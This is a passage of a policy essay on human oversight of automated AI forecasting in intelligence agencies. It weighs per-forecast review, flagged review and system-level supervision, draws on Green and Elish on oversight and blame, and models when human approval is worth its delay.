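A change in the forecast may not reflect any event in the world. If the system averages five runs a day and single runs have a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two days' averages has a standard error of about 5 points. A rise from 64 to 72 percent could therefore be noise, but a language model asked to explain it will usually attribute it to something in the morning's news. To check, the agency can rerun the system today on yesterday's evidence. If that also gives about 72 percent, the new articles didn't cause the rise. When a vendor replaces the model, the agency can run the old and new versions on the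 same evidence, provided it has kept the old one.

Software can also check that forecasts are consistent with one another, for example that the probability of a closure by 1 April is no lower than the probability of one by 1 March. Conflicts with human assessments need more care. If the agency told officials last week that a closure was unlikely, it can't simply send them a forecast of 72 percent this morning. The directive requires agencies to fully consider significant differences in judgement and bring them to customers' attention. Software can find the conflict, but someone has to decide which judgement the agency stands behind or whether to publish both.

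To check accuracy, suppose the agency collects 100 independent forecasts near 72 percent. If the system is well calibrated, about 72 of the events will happen, give or take nine. That is enough forecasts to detect a system whose predicted events happen only 55 percent of the time, but not one whose events happen 66 percent of the time. Straits rarely close, so most of the 100 forecasts would have to concern other things, and a good record on elections and oil prices may not show that the system can predict closures. The agency can build a record by running the system for several months without releasing its forecasts, but it will probably have to act without a record on strait closures.

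### What agencies have disclosed

Around 2017, ODNI held a public contest to see how well an algorithm could imitate a human-made intelligence report. According to Breaking Defense, the best entry looked good but didn't make much sense.

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, disclosed that the agency had for the first time used AI to produce an intelligence report. Accounts of his speech differ on how much people were involved. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports only that the CIA used AI to generate it. Politico's article, which Simple News Channel reposted as *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), calls the report "autonomous", and Semafor went further, saying it was produced "without human involvement". But *AI+Intelligence Summit*, from the event's host, SCSP, calls the report "AI-assisted", which could describe a document that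 a person planned and edited.

None of these accounts quotes Ellis on the report. Defense One, which had a journalist at the event, quotes other parts of the speech. The fullest first-hand record is probably in the summit recordings that SCSP put online, but no transcript appears to be public.

An attendee's blog post, Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), describes the report as a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies. No other account confirms this description. If it is right, the report may have passed on information from a source and contained no finished analysis. The CIA has not disclosed the report's subject, who read it, whether anyone approved it, or whether it contained a forecast.

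Ellis also said that the agency would ensure that "human beings are the ones making key decisions". In June, CIA Director John Ratcliffe similarly said that "only people can decide which path to follow" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). He also said that the CIA could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology and would correct course as it went. Neither man said whether releasing a forecast counts as a key decision. According to The Cipher Brief, Ellis said analysts were still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them.

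The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has been more open about its labels. *'No human hands'* (Freedberg, 2025), in Breaking Defense, quotes the agency's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, on a template that surrounds each fully automated product with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth thought it important that combat commanders, the defence secretary and the president know that no human had touched what they were looking at. The Cipher Brief also reports that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

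These products are a limited precedent for the strait forecast. Imagery software typically identifies what is already there, such as two ships at a pier. An analyst can check its output against the picture, but nobody can check the strait forecast that way before 1 March. The public accounts include no forecasts among the imagery products, though some may exist.

### Three ways to oversee 5,000 forecasts

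Suppose the strait forecast is one of 5,000 that the system updates every day. An agency could have analysts review all of them, review only those that a rule flags, or supervise the system without approving individual forecasts. The table compares the work each option would take. The five- and twenty-minute figures, the number of flags and the sample size are assumptions.

| Arrangement | Daily work | Analyst-hours a day | Analysts on eight-hour shifts |
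| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-forecast review | 5,000 forecasts at 5 minutes each | 417 | 52 |
| Review of flagged cases | 200 flagged and 50 random forecasts at 20 minutes each | 83 | 10 |
| System-level supervision | 50 random forecasts at 20 minutes each, and three full-time supervisors | 41 | 5 |

Reviewing every forecast takes even more staff than it seems. To keep 52 analysts on duty seven days a week, with each working five, the agency would need about 73 before allowing for leave. Five minutes is enough to read a rationale but hardly enough to open its sources. At twenty minutes per forecast, the work would take about 1,667 hours a day and need 208 analysts on duty. If an agency insisted on reviewing everything with fewer people, automation bias would mostly lead them to approve forecasts without properly checking them. The Cipher Brief notes that analysts can now receive a machine's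 findings in seconds and then wait hours or days for coordination, validation or approval, which defeats the purpose of a daily update.

This arrangement suits a short list of forecasts. The strait forecast belongs on it if it will go into a president's briefing, or if a high number would lead to ships being sent to sea. Thirty such forecasts at an hour each would take four analysts about a working day. McMahon's proposed amendment to Directive 203 would push agencies towards this arrangement by requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain it. Directive 505, which ODNI issued seven months after his report, requires only that staff be able to reject a finding.

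**Review of flagged cases** depends on which forecasts are flagged. A sensible system would flag any forecast that crosses into a new likelihood band, relies on a single source, contradicts a published assessment, or covers a subject where a mistake would have very serious consequences. The agency would hold these forecasts until an analyst had looked at them and release the rest.

Some bad forecasts will not trigger a flag. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 are seriously wrong on a given day and the flags catch 30. The other 20 are among 4,800 unflagged forecasts, and a daily random sample of 50 will include one of them about every five days. That is too few for the sample to be any use in stopping individual mistakes, but over a month it would include about six, enough for the agency to notice that its flags miss a particular kind of error and add a flag for it. This arrangement suits routine products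 for officials who follow a region and will weigh a forecast against other reporting.

**System-level supervision** can be slow to reveal a fault. If a fault raises the average Brier score from 0.12 to 0.15, and individual scores typically vary by 0.2, supervisors would need about 180 independent outcomes to see the change clearly. If questions stay open for 90 days on average and about 56 resolve each day, collecting those outcomes could take as little as three days. In practice it would take longer, because one war can settle dozens of questions at once, and a fault that affects only long-range forecasts may not show up for months. Supervisors therefore also need faster signals, such as broken citations or hundreds of forecasts moving together after a software update.

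The pre-mortem McMahon suggests would help them decide what to look for. One committee would write scenarios for how an agency might use the tool in a crisis, and another would work out how it could contribute to an intelligence failure. For the strait, the second committee might point out that the system and the prediction market could end up copying each other.

This arrangement suits forecasts that analysts use inside the agency, for example to decide which of 5,000 subjects deserve attention or where to ask for more collection. A mistake in these forecasts wastes some time, but they reach officials only through an analyst. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, made the related argument at SCSP's summit that analysts should be free to experiment widely without exposing policymakers to unrefined outputs. The arrangement could also suit published forecasts on subjects such as food prices,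 where outcomes arrive quickly and no single error does much harm.

The supervision a forecast needs can change over time. The strait forecast might need only system-level supervision in October, when the probability is 4 percent. Once crews start loading mines, or an official asks about sending ships, the agency should have an analyst review each update.

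## Should human oversight be a condition on automated forecasting?

An agency may find its analysts' reviews useful without wanting a rule that every forecast be reviewed before release. Showing that reviews sometimes help is therefore not enough to justify such a rule.

A condition requiring human oversight also has to specify the kind of oversight. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction. In forecasting, that means reviewing each forecast. He thinks governments should stop relying on this kind of oversight, but he rejects letting algorithms run by themselves. A critic of mandatory review can therefore still want close supervision, and most of the dispute is about whether someone has to approve each forecast.

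### Someone has to answer for the judgement

Suppose an agency forecasts that country X is about to invade an ally, and the ally bombs X's airfields, but X had planned only an exercise. Congress will want someone to explain why the agency expected an invasion. Nobody can put a machine under oath or dismiss it, and the engineers who run it may be unable to explain this particular forecast. If a forecast that may lead to the use of force needs someone who can justify it, an analyst should have to adopt it as her own before the agency releases it.

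*After the Intelligence Cycle*, a proposal for AI-native analysis in The Cipher Brief, accepts much of this, although its authors are enthusiastic about automation and build such programmes themselves. It proposes that software sort incoming reports and update forecasts continuously. But it leaves the judgement to analysts, because a model's explanation may not show why it reached a conclusion. The system would record each analyst's judgement when she made it and never change the record. The agency could then score her judgements and trace a mistake to, say, the weight she gave one source.

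None of that recording requires a human forecaster. An agency can preserve a machine's forecasts in the same way and test them by removing sources. The paper concedes that analysts formed many past judgements reflexively and recorded them poorly. It also says that its own method has not yet been proven against a long track record.

An official can also answer for a forecast she did not make, as agency heads already do for thousands of reports they have never read. She could explain why the agency trusted the system, how it had performed, and who had tested it. That would probably be good enough for a forecast of food prices, but a congressional committee asking why the agency expected an invasion might reasonably find it a poor answer.

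### Refusing to sign

One argument for requiring an analyst to approve automated forecasts is that it protects dissent. Officials sometimes press an agency for a convenient answer. An analyst who disagrees can refuse to approve the text, insist on a footnote, as the State Department's intelligence bureau did in 2002, or go to the ombuds. Nobody has the chance to refuse if a forecast goes out without anyone's approval.

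Analysts can give in to pressure, however, and most of those who worked on the Iraq estimate did not dissent from its main judgements. A machine has no career to protect, but an official could put pressure on the people who configure it. One new instruction, such as to treat defectors' claims as reliable, could change every forecast that uses those claims, and the official would not have to persuade any country analysts. A log of changes to the system would help if someone outside the official's chain of command read it.

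Analysts can also dissent without the power to block a forecast. An agency could let them attach their own probability and reasons to any machine forecast and forbid managers to remove these additions. An official might then see a 70 percent chance of invasion from the machine and 20 percent from the country analyst. This would protect dissent without delaying forecasts that nobody disputes, so the need to protect dissent is a stronger argument for letting analysts object than for requiring them to approve each forecast.

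### One fault and twenty missed crises

Suppose 20 country desks each have a 5 percent chance of missing a major crisis in a given year. If their mistakes are independent, five or more desks will miss a crisis in the same year only about once in 400 years. Now suppose all 20 rely on one model and miss a crisis only when that model has a fault, which happens in one year out of 20. The average is still one missed crisis a year, but all 20 misses come in the same year.

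CSIS has warned that an adversary could corrupt a widely used model's data. An adversary who did so could cause such a year deliberately. An agency could also lose access to its model. On 12 June 2026, the US government used an export control to force Anthropic to cut off access to its two most powerful models, according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. Two weeks later, the government let a restricted group of US partners use one of them again. The episode is not known to have interrupted any agency's forecasts, but an agency that relied on a single commercial model would have had to find a replacement at once.

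An analyst who checks every forecast may catch what the model misses, as supporters of this requirement hope, if she works from her own sources. But if analysts at 20 country desks have spent a year reading the same model's forecasts, they may have come to share its assumptions. Each analyst also sees only her own country's forecasts, so she may take an unusual number for a local problem. A supervisor who compares all 20 desks can see that their forecasts went wrong on the same day.

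A second model from another developer might therefore offer better protection than 20 reviewers. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, since they are trained on much of the same text and use the same news. An agency would have to measure how often its two models miss the same events before treating them as independent.

### Keeping the skill to check a machine

People need forecasting skill to judge whether a machine's forecast is sensible, and they keep that skill by forecasting. An agency that hands the work to machines may find ten years later that nobody can check their forecasts. Green cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described this problem in a classic 1983 paper. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, then ask the same staff to monitor the machine. Monitoring is harder than the original task, and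 the staff now get less practice.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a crash that shows what can happen when people are unprepared to take over from an automated system. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The fatal error could have been easily fixed, but the autopilot had disconnected, and French investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying the plane by hand at high altitude.

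Mandatory approval would do little to prevent this loss of skill, because an analyst who approves 400 forecasts a night gets little practice at making them. She would keep her skill better by making independent forecasts on a random sample of questions, as suggested earlier, and finding out how accurate they were. The agency could leave some of those questions entirely to analysts. It would also have to keep hiring and training junior analysts whose forecasts it did not strictly need, which may be hard to justify when budgets are tight.

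### Forecasts that trigger action

An official normally decides how to act on a forecast, but that protection is weak if action follows almost immediately. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes cyber operations in which collection, analysis, decisions and effects happen continuously instead of one after another. If a system forecasts an intrusion at 02:00:00 and blocks a foreign network at 02:00:05, the duty officer is only nominally in the loop. In such cases the forecast is practically the decision, so a person should check it before it takes effect.

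A reviewer with five seconds can do no more than an officer could in the same time, so adding a reviewer helps only if the agency slows the action down. It can do that for some actions but not others. A wrongly blocked network can be back online in minutes, so the agency could let the system act and have someone review the decision afterwards. Doing the same with an attack on a power station would be reckless. The agency should therefore have to pause before dangerous acts, however it produced the forecasts behind them.

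### When approval becomes a signature

Green examined 41 policies and guidance documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Agencies can easily evade a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone press a button. Discretion does not help much if people use it badly, and none of the seven documents that required meaningful involvement defined it precisely.

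Green's evidence comes mostly from courts, policing and welfare. Police in London judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. Green argues from such cases that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it makes a bad system look safe. An agency might then buy a forecasting system it would otherwise have rejected, reasoning that an analyst will catch the mistakes.

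To test human oversight, it would be better to plant known errors among the forecasts and count how many the reviewers find than to track how often they disagree with the system. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often. That would be a bad rule for forecasting, because reviewers of an accurate system should agree with it most of the time, and a quota of disagreements would push them to change good forecasts.

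Intelligence analysts might also do better than Green's police officers and judges, particularly if they have reports that the model was not given. The record is mixed even in Green's field, since child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Still, the experiments on reviewers described earlier give an agency little reason to assume that its own review works. Green would require the agency to prove that it does before adopting the system, which seems fair.

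### Blame without control

Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the people who designed and bought it.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered, and the operators relied on a misleading substitute. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had ignored trouble with the plant's filters for weeks, and the control room was poorly designed, a problem that one agency report left to the end.

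An analyst who approves machine forecasts could easily be blamed for errors she had little chance to catch. Suppose she has five minutes to review a forecast that comes with a clear rationale and a list of citations, but she cannot open the most sensitive source. If the forecast helps to start a war, the people who chose the system, set her quota and denied her access can say that she approved it. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

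This is a good argument against making people approve what they cannot check. It is weaker against requiring approval from an analyst who has a day to review the forecast, access to the sources and the authority to reject it. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made real mistakes, and a reviewer who approves an obviously bad forecast has made one too. Holding a senior official responsible instead of the reviewer does not remove the problem if the official inherited the system and has no power to switch it off.

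### Delay and competition

Review can lower accuracy when the machine is the better forecaster. Reviewing thousands of forecasts a day would also require hundreds of analysts, and with fewer, most questions would go unanswered. Critics of mandatory review add that competitors will not wait. If a rival service acts on its forecast at nine and the American forecast is still in review at noon, the American forecast may be correct but too late to use.

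In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, former CIA senior analyst Schlickenmaier warns that without radical change the intelligence community could become obsolete before it realizes it. He had already pointed out in *Agile Analysis* (2023) that commercial satellite imagery led public discussion of Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine. Officials who find the agency slow can now buy analysis elsewhere.

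In his June speech, CIA Director John Ratcliffe argued for speed and promised to take "smart risks" with AI, as DiMolfetta reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026). Most of the delay he complained about was in procurement. According to Ratcliffe (2026), the CIA used to take up to 24 months to acquire a technology agency-wide and at least nine more to assess its security, and it now aims to finish most acquisitions within six months. An agency can usually spare an hour to check an important forecast if it has saved two years buying the system.

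Ratcliffe also promised to correct course, which the agency can do only where it can see its mistakes and undo them. It can fix a bad inflation forecast the next month, but a better warning does little good after a false one has led to an air strike.

Not every customer wants the fastest answer. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that the intelligence community should offer methodological rigour where others may aim for speed, scale and profit. That is sensible for a forecast that an official will use next month but less persuasive for a missile warning, so the competition argument has to be made separately for each kind of forecast. Nobody has published a count of how often human review made a forecast arrive too late to be useful.

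### The official as the human in the loop

An official who receives a forecast can ignore it, ask for another opinion or weigh it against costs the forecast does not include. If the purpose of oversight is to keep a person between a machine and an act of force, the official already fills that role, and a second person in the agency may be unnecessary. Green gives this view some support when he says that machine learning may suit pure prediction problems but not decisions that balance a prediction against other considerations.

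But officials may not weigh forecasts as independently as this assumes. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. When they saw a risk score, they gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without noticing. An official who sees "70 percent chance of attack" might likewise give more weight to the threat of attack and less to the consequences of striking first.

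Green also discusses a Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis*, in which the court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that can never change a decision is useless, and one that can change it needs to be good enough for that purpose. The same is true of forecasts, so an agency should care just as much about a forecast's accuracy when officials are free to disregard it.

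The official is also poorly placed to find the mistake, because her review catches different errors than an analyst's would. She can judge whether an evacuation is justified, but she probably can't tell that two reports in the rationale came from the same dinner conversation.

### Four conditions on two forecasts

A rule-maker has at least four options. Two examples can show how each would apply: a monthly forecast of whether inflation in each of 60 countries will exceed 10 percent, and a warning that one state is about to attack another.

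| Condition | Inflation forecast | Warning of imminent attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An analyst approves every forecast | Affordable each month, but may reduce accuracy | Stops some false alarms, but uses up warning time |
| An analyst approves a forecast only before a grave or irreversible act | Rarely applies | The warning goes out at once, but a first strike has to wait |
| The agency releases forecasts only with a scored record, audits and a label | Works well because outcomes arrive every month | Reveals frequent false alarms, but hardly tests for missed attacks |
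| A named official answers for the system | Probably enough alongside a scored record | Needed, but does not stop a particular false warning |

**Approval of every forecast** would take little time for the inflation series, since 60 forecasts a month at 20 minutes each take 20 hours. Daily updates would raise this to about 600 hours. A stronger objection than the time required is that analysts may make the forecasts worse, because the system has plenty of data and most of the relevant information is public.

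For the attack warning, whether approval helps depends on the time available and on what people will do with the warning. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true. Review stops a share *c* of false warnings, each of which would have cost *F*. It wrongly blocks a share *b* of true warnings at a cost of *L* each, and delays the remaining true ones at a cost of *D* each. It is worth having if

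(1 − *p*) × *c* × *F* > *p* × [*b* × *L* + (1 − *b*) × *D*]

Suppose 30 percent of warnings are true, and review stops 60 percent of the false ones and 5 percent of the true ones. Losing a true warning costs 100 units. The results for three situations are:

| Response to the warning | Cost of acting on a false one (*F*) | Cost of delay (*D*) | Benefit of review | Cost of review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
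| Move aircraft, with hours to spare | 10 | 2 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Move aircraft, with minutes to spare | 10 | 20 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Strike first, with minutes to spare | 1,000 | 20 | 420 | 7.2 |

Human review makes sense when there is time for it, but not when the aircraft have only minutes to leave. It does make sense if the response is a first strike, because attacking a country that was not about to attack would do so much harm. These numbers are invented, and officials would have to decide how bad a needless war is compared with a lost air base, but the ranking holds over a wide range of values.

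**Approval before a grave act** follows this pattern better than a rule about every forecast. The requirement should apply to the act because an agency often can't know how people will use its forecasts. The inflation forecast may be routine until an official cites it as evidence that a government will fall and proposes to evacuate an embassy, and an analyst should check it then. The system could send the attack warning, clearly labeled, to air crews and commanders immediately, while the rules forbade a strike until an analyst had examined the evidence. Someone would have to list the grave acts in advance, since an official in a hurry will be tempted to call her own plan reversible. The nuclear provision of the rescinded 2024 framework was one entry for such a list.

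The system's past scores are a suitable basis for releasing its inflation forecasts, because sixty countries produce 720 outcomes a year to check them against, although a jump in oil prices can affect many of those outcomes together. An audit should also check whether governments publish honest figures. Otherwise the system could score well by predicting false statistics, and the agency could tell officials that prices are stable when they are rising sharply.

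Attacks are too rare for the agency to judge from the system's record whether it would detect one. The agency can count false alarms and test whether the system detects smaller events that usually come before an attack, such as the movement of field hospitals. It should tell readers that the system's attack warnings have no proper track record.

A named official is useful in both cases if she can stop the system, has money for audits and takes part in the decision to buy it. She should also have to defend that decision before anyone uses the system. Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing and wait until the public or a democratically accountable body approves it. Agencies could not publish the full justification for most intelligence systems, but the congressional intelligence committees could review and approve those systems in secret.

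Green argues that people should do all the work when a decision needs discretion and an algorithm is not trustworthy enough for the stakes. On a strict reading, that would rule out an automated attack warning. This seems too cautious if the warning's immediate effect is to make someone look at a satellite image. A machine that is often wrong can still be useful if its readers know how often it is wrong and nobody can start a war on the basis of its warning alone.

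The inflation forecasts need a record, audits, a label and a responsible official. The attack warning needs these as far as possible, and also an analyst's approval before anyone uses it to justify force.

### Which disputes evidence could settle

Agencies could resolve several of these disagreements by testing. An agency could plant errors in forecasts to see whether reviewers examine the forecasts or merely sign them. To find out whether skills decline, it could have analysts make unaided forecasts twice a year and compare desks that adopted automated forecasting early with desks that adopted it late. It could run two models on the same live questions and count how often both were wrong. It could also log when each forecast was ready, when it reached an official and when the official made her decision, to see how often review made the forecast arrive after the decision.

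Researchers could also test Green's claim that oversight creates false security by giving officials the same flawed forecast in an exercise and telling half of them that an analyst had approved it. If those officials asked fewer questions and relied on the forecast more than the other half did, the approval would have weakened their own scrutiny. An agency would have to weigh that harm against the benefit of the errors its reviewers caught.

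Accuracy tests would not settle the argument about accountability. Even if a machine forecast wars better than any analyst, and human review reliably made its forecasts worse, some people would still hold that a state should use force only on a judgement that a person has reached and can defend. Others would think it wrong to accept more mistaken wars in order to have a person to question afterwards.

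Elish's argument mixes the two kinds of dispute. An agency can find out how long a reviewer had, which sources she could open and whether anyone had ever let her block a forecast. How much control she needed before it was fair to blame her is a moral and legal question, and the agency should settle it before asking her to sign anything.
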